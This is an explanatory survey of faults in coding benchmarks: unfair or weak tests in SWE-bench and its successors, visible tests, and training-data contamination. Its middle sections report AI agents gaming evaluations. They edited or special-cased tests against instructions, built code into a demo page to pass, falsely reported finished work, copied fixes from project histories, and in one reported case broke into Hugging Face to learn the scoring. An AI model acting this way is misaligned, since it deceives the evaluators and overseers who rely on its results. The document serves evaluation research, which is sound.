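A bug report usually leaves more behavior unspecified than a docstring does, so tests paired with a bug report are more likely to reject correct programs. The main example is SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023 and takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) and the pull request (a proposed set of changes) that resolved it. The accepted code change, called the gold patch, serves as the reference implementation. The model receives the issue text and the project from before the fix, and has to write its own patch.

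SWE-bench uses two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests, also called regression tests, pass before and after the fix, and they catch patches that break something else. SWE-bench counts a patch as a solution only if it passes every test of both kinds, all of which are hidden from the model.

The problem arises because the fail-to-pass tests come from the pull request. A contributor writes them to confirm one particular fix, often with its function names and error messages in mind. Other contributors can read the fix alongside the tests, so nobody in the project needs tests that accept every possible solution.

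In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the worst cases. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that it considered sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

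| Finding | Share of the 138 problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Unstated requirements | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faulty problems | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI judged the faulty problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written, even for the best model or a person. The 59.4% figure applies only to a sample of problems that a good model struggled with. Bad tests make problems harder to solve, so such a sample will contain an unusually large share of faulty ones. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up about 16% of SWE-bench Verified.

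One of the over-strict cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. Python programmers can add type hints, which are notes that a value should be a string or a number, for example. In the issue, a user complained that pyreverse ignored these hints, gave a short class as an example, and showed the line they wanted to see in the diagram.

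The contributor who fixed this issue wrote a new helper function named get_annotation, and the test file begins by importing it. The name does not appear in the issue. A model's patch could read type hints correctly and draw the right diagram, but the import fails if the patch gives its helper another name or puts it somewhere else. Python then stops before running any test in the file, so the patch fails without its diagram being checked.

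The example of an unstated requirement comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function nthroot_mod takes three numbers a, n and p, and looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the root x = 0 when a is divisible by p. Zero is a root in that case because 0ⁿ and a both leave remainder 0. For example, with a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, the function should include 0 in its answer but doesn't.

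A model can repair this by adding a check for the case where p divides a. The pull request behind the problem fixed three separate issues with nthroot_mod and, among other changes, extended the function to composite (non-prime) values of p. SWE-bench gave the model the text of only one issue but kept the tests for all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. The tests were reasonable for the full pull request but unfair to a model that had seen only one of the three issues.

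### Longer instructions and a second audit

Giving the model more information might help. SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench with longer tasks, supplements the issue with a list of requirements and the names of new functions. OpenAI, which had recommended the benchmark in February, examined its 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026.

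An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly faulty. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents that could access the project and run its tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of all 731. In the second, five engineers examined each task and formed a view before reading the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so both percentages leave out any faults that the filter missed.

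Some tests were too strict, some prompts omitted requirements that a reader couldn't reasonably infer, and some test suites were so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. The reviews differed most on weak tests, which were the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

The reviewers also found prompts that contradicted the tests. In one task, the model must write a function, to_markdown, that turns a table-of-contents entry into a line of text. The prompt specifies the spacing exactly and gives examples with one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two spaces, so a model that follows the prompt exactly will fail.

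*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of the benchmark, lists 141 tasks whose tests required behaviour, names or files that the instructions never stated. Its team repaired 119 of them and discarded 22. The paper also lists 34 tasks with insufficient tests, of which the team discarded 33. The team probably repaired more of the first group because a missing requirement can be added in a sentence or two, while a weak test suite needs new tests that someone then has to check for fairness.

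Adding sentences to the instructions can also give away the answer. The same team found 22 tasks whose instructions revealed details of the tests or the solution, and noted that long lists of requirements often transcribed the reference patch. With enough detail, the model can copy out a design instead of solving the problem.

Other designers look for missing requirements before they release a benchmark. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications for 5,600 requests, based on the tests that developers had added. Two models then attempted every request without seeing the tests and solved 78% between them. The team checked the rest for behaviour that the tests required but the specification omitted, and either rewrote the specification or kept the task as hard but fair. Finally, models from three families compared each specification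 with its tests, and rewriting continued until all three accepted the same wording. A successful attempt shows that at least one program written from the specification can pass the tests, though a different correct program might still fail.

### Stronger tests can become too strict

Weak tests are common on SWE-bench Verified too, but they are hard to measure. A researcher who writes a new test needs to know the correct behavior, and the obvious source is the gold patch. The gold patch determines every detail, including those the bug report leaves open.

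A project called SWE-ABS ran into this problem. It generated stronger tests for all 500 tasks, partly by writing plausible but wrong patches and then looking for tests that reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that the SWE-ABS team inspected the new tests before its main evaluation and found that, in 53 tasks, some were tied to particular behaviour of the gold patch. The team revised or removed those tests. The final suite rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about 20%. The inspection makes that figure more credible, but the figure still depends on how many over-strict tests the team missed.

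*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports an even higher figure. An AI auditor searched for tests that an agent's patch fails and the gold patch passes, and found at least one for 26.8% of the patches that had passed every original test. The paper treats each such test as evidence of a wrong patch, but if the bug report permits both behaviours, the test shows only that two acceptable programs differ. The auditor may also have missed differences in other patches, so the true share of wrong patches could be higher or lower than 26.8%.

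*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, separates these cases. When its agents find behaviour that the reference implements but the official tests don't check, they look for a clause in the prompt that states it. If the prompt states or clearly implies the behaviour, a program without it is wrong and the official tests were too weak. If a reader couldn't tell whether the behaviour was necessary, the prompt is at fault. If the behaviour is incidental, a reviewing agent rejects the new test.

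When agents write tests from scratch, one agent can also miss fewer violations than another but reject more correct programs. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol caught violations on a share of tasks eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.3 did, but the share on which it rejected correct programs was also eight points higher. Sol would have seemed the better tester if they had counted only the violations caught.

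A project's maintainers can judge patches without relying on tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the fact that they accepted only 68% of the original human patches when reviewing them again.

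Half is too high an estimate of the share of programs that are wrong. Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but they also rejected patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and such patches can fully satisfy the bug report. METR's models also had one attempt each, while human contributors normally revise their work after a review, so the study does not show that models cannot write acceptable patches.

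### Detecting over-strict tests automatically

One wrong program that passes is enough to prove that tests are too weak. A failing program doesn't prove that they are too strict, because the program might just be wrong. Someone has to compare it with a specification in ordinary English, which is why OpenAI's audits needed so many engineers.

Aggarwal and Hu (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, November 2026) asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge whether every correct fix that competent developers might write for a task would pass its new tests. The models were to imagine developers who know the project and have read the specification, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Each model read the specification and the new tests, but not the project's code or the gold patch.

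The models answered on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The tests check what the specification describes |
| 2 | The tests add only what a careful reader would infer |
| 3 | The tests require one valid choice among several, such as an exact message |
| 4 | The tests check how the programmer wrote the fix, such as a private function or an unmentioned name |

A task counted as over-strict only if both models gave it a 3 or a 4. Aggarwal and Hu developed their instructions on one set of tasks and measured the error rates on another. The models flagged 100 of 112 tasks that human reviewers had judged over-strict. They also flagged 4 of 94 tasks that reviewers had cleared and almost all leading agents had solved. GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have wrongly flagged 17 of the 94, so requiring agreement prevented 13 false flags. Both groups consist of clear cases, though, and the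 method may do worse on borderline ones.

Across the full benchmarks, the models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). If they wrongly flag about 4% of sound tasks, about 20 of the 117 would be false alarms. The figure for SWE-Bench Pro is less certain because there was no set of tasks known to be sound for measuring false alarms.

The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Over-strict tests would produce such a gap, but so would a method that flags hard tasks. To separate the two explanations, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the flagged tests to remove only requirements that the specification left open. Each rewritten suite still had to reject the unfixed project and accept both the gold patch and the patches that had already passed. The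 researchers then ran the new tests on 2,186 patches that had failed the original ones, and 1,331 (61%) passed.

Loosening any test lets more programs pass, including wrong ones. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the previously failing patches then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement had covered. Some of the 61% probably passed for the same reason. When the model was free to leave tests alone, it changed none of the 79 unflagged suites and most of the flagged ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because the model, Claude Opus 5.5, had also been one of the two judges.

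METR's maintainers looked at 31 failed patches from 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as about 19%, and the maintainers' standard was higher than that of Aggarwal and Hu's rewritten tests. Even so, the result suggests that many patches that pass a relaxed test would not satisfy the project's maintainers.

When the tests directly contradict the specification, a computer can prove it. *SpecGuard* (2026) has one agent translate a task's description into the proof language Lean without seeing the tests, while another agent translates the tests. Lean can then prove that any program agreeing with the translated specification must fail a test, as in the case of the two spaces in to_markdown. If the English description was mistranslated, the proof may not apply to the original task.

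### What the errors do to scores and rankings

If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed tests counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, or roughly 7 to 12 percentage points. These are upper limits, because some of the patches are wrong. The gains vary enough between submissions that 28 of the 30 would change rank.

Rankings should be more reliable when the models' scores are far apart, because a test that rejects correct programs from every model lowers all the scores and can leave their order unchanged. Such errors may therefore matter little for choosing the best model. They matter more for estimating what share of real tasks a model can do, or for deciding whether it has crossed a threshold in a safety policy, because both depend on the score itself.

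### What a professional could infer from the code

One reply to these audits is that professional programmers rarely receive complete instructions either. They read the surrounding code and follow the project's conventions. A model that can't do this is a worse programmer, and a test that exposes the weakness is valid.

*TestJack* points out that authors routinely leave out what they expect any reader to infer, which does no harm when author and reader share the same background. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a project in stages, offers some evidence of such omissions. Its team examined 60 failed stages and traced the first expectation missed in each to its source. The specifications stated 34 of these expectations explicitly and implied another 12. The remaining 14 followed from the code that the agent had been given at the start, so an agent that read only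 the specifications would have had no basis for almost a quarter of the expectations.

OpenAI made the same allowance in its July audit, giving the investigating agents access to each project because nearby code often resolves ambiguities in the prompt. Aggarwal and Hu's models did not have this access, so they may have flagged some tests that the project's conventions would justify.

A test may fairly check behavior that the specification doesn't state if the specification and the existing code together leave only one reasonable choice. Suppose every function in a project raises the same type of error for a negative number, and an issue asks for a new function of the same sort. A test may expect that error even if the issue doesn't mention it, because a programmer who chose another would have overlooked a convention visible in the existing code.

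This standard does not justify the tests in the examples above. The name get_annotation did not exist in pylint before the fix, so no one could have found it by reading. For nthroot_mod, a human contributor could have found the other two issues on the project's website, but the model received only one issue, with no indication that the tests covered more.

Sometimes the surrounding code suggests a different behavior from the one the test requires. Aggarwal and Hu describe an issue in Django, a framework for building websites, where a form for choosing dates crashed if someone submitted an enormous year. The issue requires only that the form stop crashing. For other invalid dates, the form already returned whatever the user had submitted, and a careful programmer would naturally do the same for this one, but the hidden test accepts only the text "0-0-0".

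An unfair test does not always lower scores. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged four supposedly sound tasks whose tests each required a detail that the specification did not state, such as the order of a list. Nearly all the leading submissions still passed them, evidently because the agents had made the same choices as the original programmer.

Recent scores suggest that this happens often. Claude Fable 5 reportedly solves 95% of SWE-bench Verified, which leaves only 25 of the 500 problems unsolved. If so, it solved at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible. The engineers may have underestimated how much a strong model can infer from a project's code, or the model may have seen some of the fixes during training, and a passing result doesn't show which.

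## What it takes to keep tests hidden during an evaluation

A model can pass a seemingly impossible test if it has already seen the test or the answer. Benchmark designers try to prevent this by hiding the tests, but "hidden" can mean four different things.

| Where the tests are absent | What this prevents | Does it hold for HumanEval? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The model reading the expected results in the question | Mostly, though some docstring examples repeat tests |
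| The environment the model works in | An agent opening, running or changing the tests | Only if the tester arranges it |
| Public sources | Anyone downloading the tests | No |
| Training data | The model recalling the tests or their solutions | Not for certain in models trained since the release |

HumanEval hides its tests only by leaving them out of the prompt. Chen and colleagues released every prompt, solution and test in one public file. Codex could not benefit from this release in 2021, but an agent with internet access can now download the file, and newer models may have trained on copies of it. Some designers therefore keep their tests unpublished, but even an unpublished test can reach a model through the prompt or the environment during the evaluation.

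### Docstring examples that repeat the tests

HumanEval's `solution` problem asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. All three examples in its docstring are also among its hidden tests, so the prompt gives the model some of the results that the tests check.

This overlap does little harm when the model writes one function, because the other tests use new inputs and a program that only stored the examples would fail them. It matters more when a method uses tests to choose among several programs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft developed such a method in *CodeT* (2022). Codex often produced a correct program somewhere among 100 answers, and they wanted to find it without using the hidden tests.

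CodeT has a model write both programs and tests, then runs every program on every test. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. In the basic version, a group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. Two programs that pass the same three tests score 6, while a single program that passes four tests scores 4, so CodeT picks one of the two programs in the first group. The method assumes that wrong programs rarely agree with each other by chance.

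If a prompt contains tests used for scoring, the model can copy them into the tests it writes, and CodeT then selects programs partly by those same tests. The CodeT team therefore removed the example tests from every prompt. It also ran HumanEval with the examples left in to see how much this mattered.

| Codex version | One answer, examples removed | One answer, examples kept | CodeT's choice, examples removed | CodeT's choice, examples kept |
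|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 31.7% | 44.5% | 58.6% |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0% | 34.8% | 50.2% | 60.4% |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 47.6% | 65.8% | 74.8% |

The examples barely helped Codex write a correct program on the first attempt, and in two cases the score was lower with them. But the examples raised the score of the programs CodeT chose by 9 to 14 points. Without the second experiment, a reader could have credited that gain to CodeT itself.

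Removing examples also removes part of the specification. HumanEval's `sort_array` sorts a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The docstring's wording for this sum is awkward, "sum( first index value, last index value)", and with the examples removed, CodeT ranked programs that added up the whole list above correct ones. One of the deleted examples would have ruled those programs out, because it shows the list 2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5, 6 sorted in descending order. Its first and last values add up to 8, which is even, but the whole list adds up to 21, which is odd.

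A programmer who puts examples in a docstring wants the model to use them, so choosing programs that pass them is sensible in ordinary work. It distorts a benchmark only to the extent that the same examples also count towards the score. A benchmark designer can avoid this by keeping the examples in the prompt and testing on different inputs.

### MBPP shows the model its tests

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), from Google, introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 problems written mostly by crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python. Each problem has a description, a reference solution and three assertions, each a line of code that checks one result. The prompt includes all three assertions, and the same three determine the score. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a study of program repair, points out that MBPP therefore has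 no hidden tests, unlike APPS.

The descriptions are usually one sentence long, and some are vague. One requires a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle". It doesn't specify whether larger squares count as well as the smallest ones, or how the function receives the rectangle. The assertions supply the function's name, the order of its inputs and three correct results.

Austin and colleagues varied the number of assertions in the prompt for their largest model, which had 137 billion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of its 80 answers passed.

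| Assertions in the prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None, only the function's name | 43.2% |
| 1 | 55.2% |
| 2 | 59.0% |
| 3 | 58.4% |

Most of the gain came from the first assertion, which shows how to call the function. (According to the paper's text, the difference between one assertion and three was only three problems, but the percentages work out to about 16 of the 500 test problems.) The assertions did not make up for every poor description. When the team edited the wording or the tests of 71 problems in a sample of 100, the share solved rose from 63% to 79%.

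A model that can see the tests might write a program that works only on them. To check for this, the team took 50 problems and wrote more tests to expose wrong programs. The model had solved 33 of the 50 according to the original assertions, and 29 of those also had a solution that passed the new tests. About 12% of the apparent successes were therefore wrong. This figure is based on only four problems, and it might be higher for individual programs, since a problem counted as solved if just one of 80 programs passed.

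Some of those failures would have occurred with hidden tests too. One problem requires a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. In the three assertions, the character never appears more than twice, and every one of the model's programs that the researchers examined deleted all occurrences. Those programs would have passed even if the model had never seen the assertions, so the fault is low test coverage.

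Another failure did depend on seeing the tests. The problem was to recognise Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. Only one assertion used a Woodall number, 383, and the model wrote a program that returned true for 383 and false for everything else. Austin and colleagues found that such cases were very rare.

Visible tests make the specification more exact, but a pass no longer shows that the program works on inputs the model hasn't seen. Scores also become harder to compare when some evaluations show the tests and others don't. CodeT removed the assertions from MBPP's prompts, so its scores and Google's come from different tasks, even though both are reported as MBPP.

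### Agents that can read and change the tests

Coding agents have many more ways to exploit a visible test than the models of 2021 did. An agent repairing a software project can open the test files, run them repeatedly and edit them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents use this access to pass tests without meeting the specification.

ImpossibleBench used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the task. If a function should return 4 for the input 2, for example, an altered test might require 5. Any program that passes must violate the specification, so an agent that follows the specification should score zero. One version of the benchmark changed a single expected result, while the other kept the correct check and added a second that contradicted it. ImpossibleBench excluded altered SWE-bench tasks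 that the original fix still passed, which left 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to change any and to stop and explain if they found a flaw. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the tasks whose tests had one wrong expected result and 54% of those with contradictory checks. On self-contained contest problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong expected result.

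The 54% for contradictory tests is better evidence of deliberate cheating than the 76% for tests with a single changed value. An agent might take a changed value for a correction to the task description, and it can write an ordinary program that passes. Contradictory tests require two results for the same input, for example both 4 and 5, so an agent can pass them only with a trick such as editing the tests or returning different results on successive calls.

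When the researchers hid the tests, agents passed almost none of the impossible tasks. The few remaining passes seemed to come mostly from programs written to accept a wide range of behaviour. But hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original tasks. Part of that drop may come from faults in SWE-bench's tests. For example, an agent that can't read pylint's test file has to guess the name get_annotation. Showing agents the tests can make it harder to notice a benchmark's unstated requirements, as well as the agents' shortcuts.

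Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored the normal scores. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing programs that check for a test's input and return the expected output.

Stricter instructions also helped, though less reliably. On contest problems with contradictory checks, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest, but o3's was still 33% with the strictest. The loosest prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so conflicting instructions explain some of the 92%.

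### Running tests without reading them

A tester can also let an agent run the tests without seeing the test code. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz studied this arrangement at Microsoft in June 2026 for *Building to the Test*. Their agents had to take an interactive data table written for the web framework React and rebuild it in another framework, Angular. The original program served as the specification, so the agents had no vague English description to misread. They had to deliver a library, a set of reusable components that other programmers could build into their own websites.

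The score came from 222 tests that operated the table in a web browser, for example by clicking a column header and checking the order of the rows. In some runs the agent had no access to the tests. In others it could run them without limit, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. One version of the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", and a looser version left this out. Two agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, attempted the task three times under each condition, for 18 runs.

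Components do nothing until a web page uses them, so the tests ran on a demonstration page. An agent could pass the tests by putting the sorting code in the library and having the page call it, or by writing the sorting code directly into the page. Only the first approach gives other programmers code they can reuse, and the tests did not measure that difference. The researchers therefore inspected four features in every run: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation.

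| Access to the tests | Agent | Scores out of 222 | Runs with features built into the page instead of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Could run them, as an aid | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Could run them, as an aid | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Could run them, looser instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
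| Could run them, looser instructions | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

Without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. With access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those the page did work that belonged in the library. The remaining run, in which GPT-5.5 never used the tests, scored 161. In another run, GPT-5.5 reported finishing a set of table components but delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library.

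To confirm the inspection's findings, the team disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled, because the page had its own copy of that code. In a Claude run that used its library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Hiding the test code kept the agents from copying expected results out of it, but they could still work towards whatever the tests measured, because the names and results were enough for that. Access also brought real improvement, as Claude reached 222 with its library fully in use in four of its six runs. Even in those four, it wrote no tests of its own, whereas without access it had written 10 or 11 test files each time.

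Eighteen runs on one task are enough to establish that this failure occurs, but not how common it is. The runs without access produced no demonstration page, so the researchers had to write one for each library before scoring it. A different page might have changed those scores slightly, though probably not enough to close gaps of 33 to 74 tests.

### Keeping the answer out of the environment

Hiding the tests isn't enough if the agent can find the solution. In SWE-bench and its successors, the project's later history contains the accepted fix. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents. Some models had copied solutions from project histories instead of solving the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

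Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, a benchmark from Datacurve. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points in the overall ranking, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The change in scores doesn't measure how much copying had distorted the earlier results, because DeepSWE also has different tasks.

Testers can remove the project's later history before the agent starts. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a set-up that deletes everything after the original issue and blocks network access, since the same fix is available online. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, gives the agent only the starting version of the project and blocks GitHub. CAIS warns that more capable models may still find ways around these measures.

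Evaluators should add the hidden tests only after the agent has finished, and preferably run them on another machine. An agent that can run commands may have changed the software that grading depends on, by accident or on purpose. A fresh machine that receives only the agent's code won't have those changes. Grading still involves running the agent's code, so that code needs limits too. According to the November 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Terminal-Bench 4.1 now runs such code in a separate process, as a user without special permissions.

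DeepSWE combines several of these protections. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Indexの方法論*, an earlier Japanese edition of the methodology, describes a version of DeepSWE that grades code in a separate environment and cuts off the internet while the agent works, except for the connection to the model. An agent can still search the internet through that connection if its model comes with search tools that run on the developer's servers, so Artificial Analysis had to block those tools too.

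Isolation also has to withstand agents that go looking for the grading system. In an August 2026 investigation, METR found that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the previous month, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Programmers look things up all the time, so cutting off the network makes a test less like ordinary programming. Some benchmarks leave the network on and check afterwards what the agent did. For Terminal-Bench 4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 reads the full record of every attempt that passes. The agent may install software and read documentation, and it isn't penalised for searching for the answer without finding it. An attempt scores zero if the agent obtained the reference solution or the expected results, even if it rewrote the answer in its own words. Artificial Analysis applies a similar check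 to FrontierCode, a benchmark of changes to open-source projects, using an automatic scan and then a review by Claude Opus 5.5.

These checks depend on how well the reviewing model recognises cheating. *ImpossibleBench* used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to look for cheating in the records of agents that had passed impossible tasks. They caught 86% to 89% of the cases on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the reviewing model accepted an agent's explanation that it had broken the specification to stay compatible with older code. Today's reviewing models are stronger, and a copied solution may be easier to recognise than a program written to satisfy a faulty test, so they may miss fewer cases.

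## How docstrings, solutions and tests get into training data

Cutting off internet access stops an agent from looking up a solution during an evaluation, but the solution may already be in the model's training data. Leakage into training data happens when any part of a benchmark ends up in the training set, whether the task text, the reference implementation or the tests. The training set and any model trained on it are then contaminated.

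A contaminated model hasn't necessarily memorised the material well enough to reproduce it. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) gives an example from MBPP. The task is to find the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution returns n − 1. Similar programs appeared at least ten times in the training data of StarCoderBase, an open code model, but the model wrote a function that rounds most numbers down to a multiple of ten. Given 57, it returns 50 instead of 56.

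A score can also be inflated without any leakage. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and have to choose one. Suppose two checkpoints are equally good, but by luck one scores 80% on HumanEval and the other 83%. A developer who keeps the second and reports 83% has overstated its skill, even if the training data never included a HumanEval problem. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, compare this to p-hacking, where a researcher tries many analyses and reports the most favourable. They count it as a source of contamination, but removing benchmark problems from the training data does not prevent it.

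### What each leaked part gives the model

A copy of HumanEval's public file leaks the docstrings, reference implementations and tests together. Other routes leak only some of them.

A leaked docstring probably helps a model little on its own because, as Riddell and colleagues point out, the prompt already supplies the docstring and the model only has to write what follows. But developers often collect programming prompts and have an existing model answer them, which adds a solution to any leaked docstring in the collection.

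Leaking a docstring together with its solution helps a model most, because the test prompt is the first half of a text from the training data. The solution can also help without the docstring. Prompts usually include the function's name and signature, so a model that trained on a function with the same signature can continue with the same body. The link between prompt and solution is weaker for very simple programs. Code that returns n − 1 appears in many places for many purposes, which may be why StarCoderBase didn't connect it with MBPP's description.

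Tests alone give the model inputs and expected results. In principle a model could store these and return them, as the faulty version of incr_list does to pass all three hidden tests. More plausibly, the tests would help by settling details the specification leaves open. For example, a model trained on the test file for SWE-bench's pylint problem could supply the name get_annotation, which does not appear in the bug report.

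### Copies on GitHub

In 2024, Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere searched GitHub for each of HumanEval's 164 prompts. The rarest prompt turned up 43 times, and the median prompt 99 times. Many hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that people had copied the whole dataset into their own projects.

By then, anyone who collected code from GitHub as OpenAI had done for Codex would probably collect HumanEval too, unless they filtered it out. The counts don't show how many copies a given model trained on, since developers select and filter what they collect. Matton and colleagues think the cost of alternatives encourages this kind of collecting, because one human-written example can cost dozens of dollars.

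The contents of benchmarks built from software projects can enter training data without anyone copying the benchmark. The fixes and tests in SWE-bench, for example, were online before the benchmark existed. Developers now train on the same sort of material. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which describes training data for coding agents, includes instructions for summarising a pull request from its description, related issue, commits and code changes. A SWE-bench problem has much the same parts, and the daVinci-Dev project took steps to remove samples related to SWE-bench Verified.

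### Synthetic training data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. In a typical pipeline for code, developers collect prompts, have a model write solutions and tests, and keep the solutions that pass. Some developers skip the tests if the model is strong enough.

Evol-instruct, a popular collection in 2024, had about 110,000 prompts with unchecked answers. Matton and colleagues randomly sampled HumanEval prompts, found the closest evol-instruct prompt to each, and showed three of these pairs.

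| HumanEval function | Closest prompt in evol-instruct |
|---|---|
| `longest`, which returns the longest string in a list | The same function and rules, slightly reworded |
| `make_a_pile`, which counts the stones in each level of a pile | The same pile, with an extra input that sets the pattern |
| `x_or_y`, which returns one of two values depending on whether a number is prime | The same task in wordier English and another programming language, with the same worked examples |

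The matches with HumanEval are too close to be coincidence. The function names are identical, and the `x_or_y` prompt repeats HumanEval's example with the inputs 7, 34 and 12. A person or model evidently started from HumanEval's text and altered it. The matches with MBPP are weaker evidence of copying. An MBPP task and an evol-instruct prompt both ask for the perimeter of a square, but that is a common exercise.

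Matton and colleagues then added evol-instruct to the fine-tuning data of Command R Refresh, a Cohere model. Its score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP but did not change on LBPP, a set of new problems. Leakage from HumanEval would produce these results, but LBPP is also much harder. Command R Refresh solved 71% of HumanEval and 35% of LBPP, so practice on easy problems might have raised its HumanEval score but not its LBPP score, even if no HumanEval problem had leaked.

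The researchers also suggest a more innocent explanation for some of the similarity, which is that there are only so many short, self-contained programming exercises, and a large enough synthetic dataset may cover most of them. Synthetic datasets have since become far larger. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, used about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, including material for 259 million programming tasks. It would be surprising if none of those tasks matched any of the 1,138 problems in HumanEval and MBPP.

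### Prompts that users send

When users run benchmarks on a model hosted online, the company hosting it receives the benchmark problems. If the company later samples user conversations, has people annotate them and trains on the result, those problems can enter the training data with good answers attached. Users may also have reworded or reformatted the problems, which makes them harder to filter out.

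As evidence, Matton and colleagues gave a commercial model several truncated HumanEval prompts. The paper's text describes the output as exactly matching HumanEval's reference solution, but the examples in its appendix show the model completing the docstring, not the code. One prompt contained the function name is_happy and broke off partway through a request to check a string. The output defined a happy string as one with at least three letters in which any three in a row are all different. This matches HumanEval's definition, which nobody could work out from the function name.

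The recall was imperfect. For a function that counts capital vowels in even positions, the model left out the even-position requirement, although the prompt had named HumanEval as the source. The first example is still strong evidence that the model had trained on HumanEval's text, but it doesn't show that the text came from users, because the copies on GitHub would explain the example equally well.

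### A private benchmark that leaked anyway

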